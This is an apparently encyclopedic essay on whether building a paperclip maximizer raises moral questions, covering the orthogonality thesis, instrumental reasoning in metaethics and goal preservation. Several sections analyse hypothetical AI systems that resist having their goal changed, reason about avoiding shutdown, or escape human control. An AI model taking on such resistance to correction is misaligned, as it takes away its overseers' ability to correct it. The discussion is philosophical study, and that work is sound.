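# Can a Paperclip Maximizer Be Built Without Any Moral Question Arising?

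## The paperclip maximizer and the claim that building one is a matter of wants

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment about very capable machines whose goals would strike people as pointless. Paperclips suit the purpose because they are dull, while a machine for curing cancer or winning wars would stir up people's feelings about cancer and war.

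Some people also conclude from the example that whether to build a paperclip maximizer, or any machine with a single goal, depends only on what the builder wants, and that morality need not come into it. The builder is the person or organisation that decides to make the system and sets its objective.

### Where the example comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, mentioned a machine devoted to making endless paperclips in a March 2003 message to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the same example that year in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom warns against assuming that such an intellect would have human motives. It might have a sole goal that is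 "completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips. It would resist any attempt to change that goal because it judges every option by the goal it has now, and a future self with another goal would make fewer paperclips.

The paperclip example appears again later in the paper, this time as an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

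Nobody makes a mistake in the version published nine years later. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses three possible goals for a machine, maximizing paperclips, counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever, to illustrate the orthogonality thesis. This is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom thought a machine with such a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but he added in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes.

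Yudkowsky came to think that most readers had misunderstood the story by picturing a machine that people had told to make paperclips. According to the LessWrong wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, he meant the story to show that people could give a system one goal and its internal processes could settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, as opposed to an outer alignment failure, in which people specify the wrong goal. The new name reflects this version of the story, in which the machine fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips, though nobody chose that goal.

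In both Bostrom's accident and Yudkowsky's version, no builder wanted what the machine makes. A claim about what builders want needs a different story, in which someone deliberately builds a paperclip maximizer, knowing what it is. That story is less likely than the other two, but it is where the claim is most likely to be true.

### Goals, scores and the rule for choosing

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. A paperclip maximizer has one final goal and would have many instrumental ones, such as getting steel and electricity and learning metallurgy. It might do a lot of science without any curiosity, only because knowledge leads to more paperclips. Agents with very different final goals may well share instrumental goals like these, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

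An objective function scores each outcome, and the system acts to make that score as high as possible. For a paperclip maximizer, the score is the number of paperclips, though some versions also count how long each one lasts. Any system that ranks outcomes by one measure and acts to raise it is a single-objective optimizer. The paperclip maximizer is an extreme case because no score counts as enough.

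Write $A$ for the set of actions open to the machine and $N$ for the number of paperclips that result. The machine chooses the action $a^*$ with the highest expected number:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[N \mid a], \qquad \mathbb{E}[N \mid a] = \sum_n n \, P(N = n \mid a)$$

For each action, the maximizer multiplies each possible number of paperclips by the probability that the action will produce that number, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the largest total.

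Suppose the machine has a roll of wire and an old press. It can run the press as it is, which yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, or rebuild it first, with a 60% chance of getting 2,000 paperclips and a 40% chance of wrecking the press and getting none. The first option has an expected value of 1,000 paperclips. The second has 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,200, so the machine rebuilds the press. If the chance of success were below 50%, it would run the old press. The probabilities are the machine's own estimates, and if they are bad, it is still a paperclip maximizer, though a less effective one.

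Suppose that rebuilding the press would also fill the flat next door with fumes. The total for that option is still 1,200. The neighbour can affect the choice only by changing the number of paperclips, for instance if a complaint would get the press shut down.

### The claim in steps

Nothing in the formula mentions right, wrong, fairness or harm, and it is easy to see how someone could go from there to the thought that the whole business of building such a machine lies outside morality. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

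1. A highly capable machine can have any final goal, including the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.
2. Advice about designing machines has the form "if you want X, do Y". If you want paperclips, give the machine an objective function that counts paperclips. If you want clean rivers, give it a different one.
3. Neither the machine's intelligence nor the design advice picks out one X as the correct one, so the choice of X is simply something the builder wants.
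4. Therefore whether to build a paperclip maximizer depends only on what the builder wants, and no moral question arises.

This argument has no single standard source. Its first step is a loose form of the orthogonality thesis, and its second is a fair description of how engineers talk. Both steps are quite plausible, so the conclusion can seem to need no further argument.

The argument does not come from the people who made the example famous. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom called the selection of a superintelligence's top-level goal "of the utmost importance". He recommended friendliness as that goal, and would argue that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He also warned against developers who would have the machine serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. These are moral views about which goal to give the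 machine. The 2012 paper mostly concerns what various machines would do, but Bostrom granted there that it can matter whether a machine's behaviour is morally justifiable. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) begins from the premise that the possibility of thinking machines "raises a host of ethical issues", including harm to humans and other morally relevant beings, and the moral status of the machines themselves.

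The orthogonality thesis does not supply the missing support either. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, the thesis is about which designs are possible. It does not address whether a human researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips or a nice one, and it does not imply that paperclips are as worthwhile as people or that all moralities are equal. The article's practical reason for caring about the thesis counts against step 4: a nice AI is possible, but so is a botched attempt at one, and the botched one will not decide on its own to be nice. If that is right, a builder cannot count on the machine's intelligence to correct a bad choice of goal, so the choice matters more than it otherwise would.

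### Three questions that the claim runs together

"No moral question arises" sounds like one statement. It can be an answer to any of these:

- (a) Can someone design the machine without using moral concepts?
- (b) Must the machine itself consider morality?
- (c) Is the act of building the machine open to moral assessment?

For paperclips, the answer to (a) seems to be yes. Arbital gives the example of an alien who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in earning the money. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and how to find a plan that produces a lot of them. Both are questions of fact, and a machine that only answers them and acts on the answers is a paperclip maximizer. The answer to (a) depends on the goal, though, because a designer who wanted a machine to divide scarce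 medicine fairly would need some account of fairness before writing the objective function.

Question (b) can be about performance or about blame. On performance, the Arbital article holds that the machine would do just as well if it left morality out of its calculations. When it takes a person apart for the atoms, it calculates how many paperclips will result and never calculates the value of human life, so it isn't disagreeing with anyone about that value. This account is coherent on its face, though a philosopher who thinks that any mind that understands what is right must be motivated by it would have to dispute some part of it.

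The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that "psychopath" is a sensible word for a paperclip maximizer, however terrible the machine may be. The word suggests a departure from human norms, which never applied to the machine, just as they never applied to a nuclear weapon.

The comparison is a good one, but it is a problem for the claim. A physicist can describe how a nuclear weapon works without using any moral terms, so the answer to (a) is yes. The weapon doesn't consider anything, and nobody thinks it should, so the answer to (b) is no. Yet people have argued for decades about whether it is right to build nuclear weapons, and neither side thinks the argument is a confusion about physics. They are asking (c), which is about the conduct of scientists and governments. Whatever is true of a machine's design or inner workings, someone built it, and other people can ask whether it was all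 right to do so.

A defender of the claim might answer that bombs are for killing people and paperclips are for holding paper together, but this answer has two difficulties. First, although the squiggle page calls the paperclip maximizer's goal "apparently morally neutral", it uses the example to show that a powerful machine with such a goal could destroy humanity as a side effect. Second, someone who says that building the machine is fine because paperclips hurt nobody has given a moral reason for building it, and so has taken up (c) and offered a reply.

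### Raising a moral question is different from being wrong

An act raises a moral question if it makes sense to ask whether the act is permissible, even if the answer is yes.

A hobbyist writes a program to work out how to bend the most paperclips from one roll of wire. The program controls a single press and halts when the wire runs out. Building it is surely permissible, but that is a moral verdict. It is justified because the hobbyist owns the wire, nobody gets hurt, and the press can only bend wire. The verdict might change if the wire were stolen or the program controlled a city's whole supply of steel. If morality didn't apply to building the program, it is hard to see why these details should matter.

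In ordinary speech, "no moral question arises" often means that something is so obviously fine that people rarely bother to ask about it. The claim about paperclip maximizers needs a much stronger meaning, that the question does not apply at all, just as it does not apply to the number seven. This is only a guess, but a good part of the claim's appeal probably comes from examples like the hobbyist's, where the phrase is true in its ordinary sense and the stronger sense goes unnoticed.

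The one way to defend the stronger meaning outright is to say that no moral claim is ever true. This is a serious position in philosophy, but it applies to poisoning a well as much as to building a paperclip machine. Someone who holds it doesn't need steps 1 and 2, the orthogonality thesis and the form of design advice, to reach the conclusion.

Critics of the claim can also go too far. Showing that the builder's act is open to moral assessment does not show that it is wrong, and a catastrophe involving a superintelligence is not evidence against the hobbyist's program. Many possible systems lie between that program and a machine able to take the earth apart, and whether it is wrong to build one depends on what it can do, whom it affects and what its builder had reason to expect.

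## What "should" means when it depends on a goal

On the wants view, building a paperclip maximizer depends only on what the builder wants. Much of the view's appeal comes from advice of the form "if you want X, do Y".

One example of such advice is "If you want the most paperclips, you ought to buy all the wire." Suppose it is true. One shop has all the wire in town, and the builder's press can use every metre of it and nothing else. Suppose also that the river is rising, and the townspeople need the wire to make baskets of stones for the flood bank. The rising river doesn't affect whether the advice is true, but it may affect what the builder ought to do. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how the truth of such advice relates to what a person ought to do.

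### Hume on preferences and on "ought"

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use reason to find out what causes what. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle it, but the total wouldn't interest someone who didn't care about paying. Similarly, a builder who cares about paperclips can work out that making them takes wire, but no amount of reasoning about causes will make someone care about paperclips.

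Hume concludes that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's finger. He allows only two ways for a preference to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when the builder wants wire from a warehouse that burned down last year. Or the person may choose means that won't work, such as wire too soft to hold paper. Even then, the mistake is strictly in the belief, because a preference, like thirst, doesn't represent anything and so can't be false.

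If Hume is right, a builder who prefers paperclips to a dry town has made no error of reasoning, which supports part of the wants view. (Defenders of the orthogonality thesis draw on the same passage.) But on Hume's account, the builder's preference could still be vicious. Hume thought wilful murder vicious, though he held that people discover the vice by feeling disapproval, not by reasoning about the act.

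Hume may also offer the wants view less support than it needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), many philosophers read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. Intentions and actions, like preferences, can't be true or false, so on this reading reason can't require anyone to take the means to their ends either. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the window is the only way out, yet he sits on the sill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume would have to reach the odd conclusion that he does nothing irrational. Not everyone accepts this reading, but if it is correct, Hume supports "you ought to buy all the wire" no more than "you ought to leave the wire in the shop".

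Later in the *Treatise* (reproduced at Hume Texts Online), Hume remarks that writers on morals begin with what is and is not, then move without warning to what ought and ought not to be. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he says, they should explain it and give a reason for it. People usually quote this against moralists, but it also applies to advice about paperclips. "Buying all the wire produces the most paperclips" is a statement about what is. So is "I want the most paperclips", which is about the speaker. Someone still has to explain how the two together yield an "ought".

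### Kant's two kinds of imperative, and Foot's doubt

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant divides imperatives into two kinds. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something else a person wills, so it applies to you only if you have a certain goal. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, so it applies to you whatever your goals are. Kant thought the "ought" in a hypothetical imperative was easy to explain. Setting out to produce something means thinking of yourself as its cause, so the idea of willing an end already includes the idea of using the means.

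Kant's account of technical advice closely resembles the wants view. He says every science has a practical part made up of rules for reaching possible ends, and these rules don't depend on whether the end is good. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally good as instructions if both work perfectly. "Buy all the wire" is the same sort of rule, and the builder can escape it at any time by giving up on paperclips.

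Kant, the most famous defender of unconditional duties, accepted that technical advice depends on goals. He still thought we could ask whether a poisoner should be poisoning people. He complained that parents, not knowing what their children will one day want, teach them many skills but commonly neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having.

Kant had much more trouble with categorical imperatives. No example can prove that anyone has ever acted on one, because a person who refuses to make a lying promise may secretly be acting out of fear of disgrace. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that Kant's followers had never justified the claim that morality consists of categorical imperatives.

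Foot starts from a difference in how people use "should". Suppose someone tells a traveller that he should take a certain train, believing he is going home. If the traveller is going elsewhere, the adviser has to take the advice back. Likewise, someone who tells the builder that he should buy all the wire has to take that back on learning that he has lost interest in paperclips. People don't withdraw moral judgements for this kind of reason. A townsperson who says the builder should leave the wire for the flood bank will not take it back on hearing that the builder doesn't mind floods.

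But rules of etiquette, like moral judgements, apply to people whatever they want. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't apologise for the error on learning that the member resigns tomorrow and cares nothing for the club. Yet nobody thinks club rules have special authority over people who don't care about them. So the fact that a "should" applies regardless of what people want doesn't show that it gives them a reason to act. Foot could find no good argument that moral "shoulds" are different, and suspected that philosophers were trying to give the moral "ought" a "magic force". In her view, someone who sees no reason to obey morality is open to a charge of "villainy but not of inconsistency".

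This is a real challenge to Kant, but it helps the wants view less than one might expect. Foot denies that the townsperson's remark must give an indifferent builder a reason to leave the wire, but she does not deny that it applies to the builder, or that a builder who ignores it is a villain. By Foot's test, moral "oughts" are categorical in the general sense that they apply whatever your goals are. She also did not think that morality would collapse if it gave indifferent people no reason to act, since people who love liberty and justice can fight for them as volunteers. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020), a paper on Foot and the amoralist, presents the whole proposal as her early view.

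### Does wanting paperclips give anyone a reason to buy the wire?

So far the hypothetical "ought" has looked like the safe one. It has problems of its own.

Wanting something, in the everyday sense, is too weak to create this kind of "should". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would like to own a BMW but doesn't intend to work the kind of job that would pay for it. That person isn't being incoherent, and neither is someone who likes the thought of endless paperclips but doesn't buy any wire. Kant's principle is about willing an end, which is closer to intending it. The advice should therefore read, "If you *intend* to make the most paperclips, you ought to buy all the wire."

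Suppose the builder does intend it, and knows that it will take all the wire. If that alone means the builder ought to buy the wire, then people can create "oughts" for themselves just by making up their minds. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. In the encyclopedia's example, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. It seems absurd that the ruler therefore ought to intend the murder. As Way (2012) puts it in *Rationality, instrumental*, you ought not to take the means to one of your ends if they would be wicked or crazy.

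One way out is to look at what the word "ought" governs. Write $E$ for intending to make the most paperclips, $B$ for believing that this will happen only if one intends to buy all the wire, $M$ for intending to buy all the wire, and $O$ for "it ought to be that". There are two ways to put the requirement together:

$$\text{Narrow scope: } (E \land B) \rightarrow O(M) \qquad\qquad \text{Wide scope: } O\big((E \land B) \rightarrow M\big)$$

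On the narrow-scope reading, a builder who has the goal and believes it requires buying the wire ought to intend to buy the wire. On the wide-scope reading, the builder ought to drop the goal, revise the belief, or intend to buy the wire. Any of the three would satisfy this "ought", so it doesn't follow that the builder ought to buy the wire.

The main attraction of the wide reading is that it stops the bootstrapping while still explaining what is wrong with a builder who is set on making the most paperclips, knows what that takes, and doesn't do it. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon, 2011) stresses another advantage, which is that the wide reading leaves room for something rational in clever planning for bad ends. There plainly is something rational about such planning, since a good poisoner is better at something than a bad one. A more obvious fix, on which people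 have reason to take the means only to ends they *should* have, implies that there is nothing rational about it.

Defenders of the narrow reading reply that the three ways of complying aren't equal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains, talking oneself out of the belief that the wire is necessary seems less rational than buying the wire or dropping the goal. Dropping the goal, in turn, looks more like escaping the requirement than meeting it, as Kant also describes it. The narrow reading fits both intuitions. Its defenders can avoid the bootstrapping by treating the requirement as one of coherence only. The ruler's attitudes would be more coherent if he intended the murder, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to intend it.

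The wide reading also has trouble with goals that nobody can change. A ruler who can't give up either the ambition or the belief can comply only by intending the murder. If one also ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what one ought, which is plausible, then the unwelcome conclusion that the ruler ought to intend the murder follows again. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that the reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern oneself, and that it lapses when a person can no longer revise their ends. The puzzle is a problem for a finished paperclip maximizer, which would resist any change to its goal, but much less of one for the builder, who can still decide to make something else.

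The choice between the two readings matters little for the wants view. On the wide reading, the builder's goal never yields a separate "ought" to buy the wire. On the narrow reading, taken as a rule of coherence, it yields one, but that "ought" implies nothing about what the builder has reason to do. A defender who wants more can adopt what the encyclopedia calls the Desire-Based Theory, on which people ought to do whatever best satisfies their strongest present desires. That theory does imply "you ought to buy the wire", but it also implies that a madman who most wants a nuclear war ought to press the button. Some philosophers accept this, but it is a contested theory of what people have reason to do, and the way engineering advice is phrased is no evidence for it.

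### Korsgaard on the authority behind a goal

Perhaps the "ought" in the advice has no force without some "ought" about goals. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1997) argues that the instrumental principle, the rule that one must take the means to one's ends, binds people only if other principles direct them to adopt certain ends.

The argument depends on what it means to will an end. If the builder's intention were only a strong urge, and an urge to go fishing replaced it on the way to the shop, the builder could go fishing without having failed at anything. Failure is possible only if the intention was a commitment, a kind of law that the builder laid down for their own conduct. People can bind themselves in this way only if they take their choice of an end to give them a reason to pursue it. Korsgaard traces this power of self-government to the same source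 as the moral law. If that is right, a builder who relies on "I ought to buy the wire, because I chose paperclips" has already accepted an authority that can also make buying it wrong.

Wallace (2001) calls the approach "extremely ambitious", and it has weaknesses. People sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in, and do so efficiently or badly, which is hard to explain if willing an end means endorsing it. Korsgaard also argues that someone who *always* lets idleness or timidity get in the way never really wills anything and so isn't an agent. Even if so, this gives the builder no reason to buy the wire this afternoon, since one lapse doesn't destroy anybody's agency.

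In *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2012), Camillia Kong objects that Korsgaard misreads Kant. For Kant, the hypothetical imperative is analytic because the idea of willing an end already contains the means. The categorical imperative is synthetic because it adds something that analyzing the concepts would not reveal. Kong argues that Korsgaard erases this distinction by deriving both from the idea of a rational agent, and that she also merges moral reasoning with reasoning about means and ends, which Kant kept apart. Kong borrows G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has decided to kill someone. On Korsgaard's account, he could not reason properly about the killing without willing it as a universal law, and he would then have to give it up. Kant, by contrast, thought that a person could reason carefully about means and ends without even suspecting that there is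 a moral law.

On Kong's reading, the standards for good means-end reasoning come from knowledge of cause and effect and from what works in practice. Whether buying all the wire will produce the most paperclips is a question about wire and presses. Morality is separate from these standards, which is why we can use it to judge the plan and rule it out. Kong argues that Korsgaard's account threatens this role, because we can't criticise instrumental reasoning by appealing to a constraint that is already part of it.

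Kong's objection is mostly about what Kant meant, so it doesn't refute Korsgaard's argument taken on its own. Neither position gives the wants view much support. If Korsgaard is right, the builder's "ought" involves morality. Even if Kong is right and the builder can plan without thinking about morality, the plan is still open to moral criticism.

### Finlay's answer: every "ought" has an end

The philosopher Stephen Finlay gives the wants view much better support. He holds that every "ought" is relative to some end, whether or not the speaker mentions it. When someone says that guests ought to keep their elbows off the table, for example, the unstated end is politeness. On Finlay's end-relational theory, "in order to make the most paperclips, you ought to buy all the wire" means roughly that, if the largest possible number of paperclips is made, you are more likely to have bought all the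 wire than to have done anything else instead. This meets Hume's demand for an explanation, because it treats the "ought" as a complicated claim about what is the case.

Finlay explains moral talk in the same way. A townsperson who tells the builder "you ought to leave the wire" is speaking relative to an end, such as keeping people safe from the flood. Leaving the end unstated puts pressure on the builder to share it. On his account, there is no "ought" independent of all ends that could settle which end wins. Finlay has also argued that people cannot really will an end while refusing the means they believe necessary. If so, nobody ever breaks the instrumental principle, and it doesn't need the authority that Korsgaard seeks for it.

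A critic may object that the builder and the townsperson no longer really disagree. When the builder says "I ought to buy it" and the townsperson says "you ought not to", both can be right, each relative to a different end. Finlay can answer that they still disagree about what to do, because each is urging the other to adopt an end. It is much disputed whether this captures everything people mean when they call an act wrong, and I doubt that examples about wire will settle it.

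Even if Finlay is right, the wants view doesn't follow, because an "ought" can be relative to an end that isn't the builder's. The rule about bishops holds even for a player who is bored with chess. Likewise, relative to the end of keeping the town safe, the builder ought to leave the wire, even if the builder has no interest in the town. The wants view requires the builder's goal to be the only one that counts, but on Finlay's theory no goal has that privilege.

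A builder could design a paperclip maximizer using only instrumental advice. Statements of the form "If you want the most paperclips, you ought to…" can guide every choice of wire, press, objective function and code without a moral term. "You ought not to buy all the wire" can be true at the same time without contradicting that advice, just as a dose can be correct for a poisoner's purpose even though he ought not to give it. To rule out the second "ought", the builder would have to show that no "ought" applies to people regardless of what they want, and even good advice about wire is irrelevant to that.

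## What the orthogonality thesis shows and what it leaves open

A builder can design a paperclip maximizer using only instrumental advice, but the finished machine has to do its own thinking. A machine able to run every wire factory on Earth could also read all of moral philosophy. The orthogonality thesis is the main reason to think that this reading need not make it stop or even hesitate, though it is natural to expect that it would.

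### Weak and strong forms

Bostrom pictures the thesis as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point stands for a possible agent. "More or less" allows for some odd cases, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but concedes that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material, but the goal of making paperclips is neither of these.

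Arbital distinguishes two main forms of the thesis. On the weak form, making paperclips is a tractable goal, so there is a possible agent that pursues it. A goal is tractable if a capable mind could work out how to achieve it, which rules out goals like making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. On the strong form, this agent also doesn't have to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and the only hard part of being a paperclip maximizer is working out how to make a lot of paperclips.

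The article also mentions an "ultraweak" version, in which the agent is possible but may be feeble, defective or very hard to specify. The difference matters to people the machine could affect. If only the ultraweak version is true, paperclip maximizers may never accomplish much, but if the strong form is true, one could be about as capable as any other machine with the same resources.

### Aliens, factual questions and oracles

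The simplest argument for the thesis rests on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and it would be surprising if none of them wanted paperclips. But a large number of possibilities doesn't guarantee that any of them has a given property. One commenter on the Arbital article points out that there are infinitely many integers, and none has two different prime factorizations. The article also grants that the same reasoning would give us minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A sceptic would therefore conclude that the argument supports the ultraweak version of the thesis at best.

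The aliens who pay for paperclips do more work, since people could plan well enough to earn the money. Now take away the aliens and suppose that an agent wants paperclips for their own sake. It faces the same planning problem, so it should be able to solve it too. Write $S_{\text{paid}}(U)$ for the best score on a goal $U$ that a planner could reach if someone paid it to try, and $S_{\text{own}}(U)$ for the best score that an agent with $U$ as its final goal could reach. The strong form then amounts to this:

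$$S_{\text{own}}(U) \ge S_{\text{paid}}(U)$$

The alien story shows that minds with other goals could solve the problem, which supports the weak form, but it doesn't establish the inequality. A sceptic can accept the story and still suspect that a mind that wanted *only* paperclips would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are. That blind spot might make it worse at other things, such as science.

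The argument from factual questions is an answer to this sceptic. Planning how to make paperclips involves only questions of fact, and a mind can get all of these right without a view on whether paperclips are worth having. Lacking such a view is not a blind spot, because planning doesn't require one.

No mind can think about everything, so the machine must decide which experiments to run and which problems to spend computing power on. These choices look like judgements about what matters, which complicates the argument. Arbital's answer relies on instrumental convergence. Metallurgy is useful for making paperclips, as it is for many other goals, so the machine can rank experiments by how many paperclips they are likely to lead to. If that works about as well as any other way of ranking them, the argument supports the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

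Armstrong argues from designs that accept any goal. The best-known is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it is given. If the signal tracks paperclips, AIXI pursues paperclips, and nothing else in the design has to change. The same is true of any program that keeps its objective function separate. But AIXI is incomputable, and the versions that a computer could run in principle need enormous resources. AIXI therefore supports the weak form of the thesis but leaves open whether an efficient agent could have any goal.

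To bring the argument closer to real machines, Armstrong asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must believe that there is some goal no efficient machine in our world could have, and that a human society would fail to build a machine with that goal even if it desperately wanted to and had a million years and huge resources. Armstrong finds this extraordinary. But listing these claims separately makes the case look stronger than it is, since nobody can build a machine that can't exist. Armstrong acknowledges that the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is.

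A better argument in the same paper involves an oracle, a superintelligent machine that does nothing but answer questions about the world accurately. Someone connects it to a human-level program whose goal is to make paperclips. The program asks the oracle what would happen under each plan and carries out the one that would produce the most paperclips, so together they make a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to deny that anybody could build the oracle, which is strange, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. The objection that a good enough oracle would see what the questions were for and refuse to answer assumes that the oracle must care how people use its answers, which nobody has shown.

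The oracle argument supports only the weak form, since a machine that must keep consulting another may well be slower than a single machine. Armstrong also admits that the paper does not prove the thesis for machines that people could actually build. Even if a machine is possible, it may not be likely. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) points out that natural selection would hardly produce a species that pursued its own extinction. A more modest claim may be enough for practical purposes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to be, roughly, that high intelligence does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

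### Whether the machine would keep its goal

A mind that can rewrite itself might start out wanting paperclips and end up wanting something else. In the usual argument against this, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can see that taking it would lead to murders. A paperclip maximizer would refuse a pill that would make it kind for a similar reason. If this is right, it removes one obstacle to the strong form, since a capable machine could go on wanting paperclips without any special defect.

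*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, challenges the argument. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means. But an agent that drops its goal no longer has it when the failure happens, so they argue that it never fails to pursue a goal it has. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argues that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one.

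The dispute is partly about which kind of agent one has in mind. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ for the scoring rule the agent has now, and $V_t$ for the rule it will have at time $t$. Another participant in the discussion contrasts two kinds of agent:

$$\text{(i)}\ \max \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{(ii)}\ \max \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

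Suppose the machine can make 100 paperclips a day for ten days, or switch to baking cakes after the first day. An agent of type (i) scores the whole future by paperclips, so it compares 1,000 paperclips with 100 and keeps its goal. An agent of type (ii) scores each day by whatever it wants on that day, so it would switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. A paperclip maximizer is of type (i) by definition, and it would press the button. The paper may well be right that instrumental rationality alone doesn't force every agent to be of type (i). But one of its authors grants in the discussion that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to preserve its goals, and a builder who wants endless paperclips would presumably choose type (i).

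Even a type (i) agent would sometimes change its goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, its captor will make and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

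In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) treat such situations as counterexamples to a "strong" thesis. Unlike Arbital, they use "strong" to mean that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in *every* environment. Their cases do not refute the claim that each combination is possible in some environment. The machine in the Kebnekaise story also changes its goal without any moral reasoning.

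### General intelligence and second thoughts

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that defenders of the thesis use "intelligence" in two senses. When they warn that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, a greater degree of the kind humans have. When they argue that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. They doubt it for general intelligence, because a general intelligence can step back from what it is doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point isn't to win. People reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them.

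Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories about AI risk, such a program could realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. To have these thoughts, it has to consider more than the game itself. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't then also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call the line between the two sorts of thought arbitrary.

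Häggström answers that the program could consider the thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes false claims harder to believe, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false when both lead to the same number of wins. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips.

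The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent machine could have the narrower goal and keep it. Häggström's reply assumes that it could, and he admits to "a bit of circularity" here.

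Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, identifies a different mistake. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no interest in doing what they recommend. Müller and Cannon can reply that humans do act on moral reflection. Dung's first answer is that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This doesn't fit very well with people who starve themselves for a cause. The second answer, that humans and AI systems may work differently, is more convincing. Humans show that some general intelligences revise their goals, but to refute the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that all of them must.

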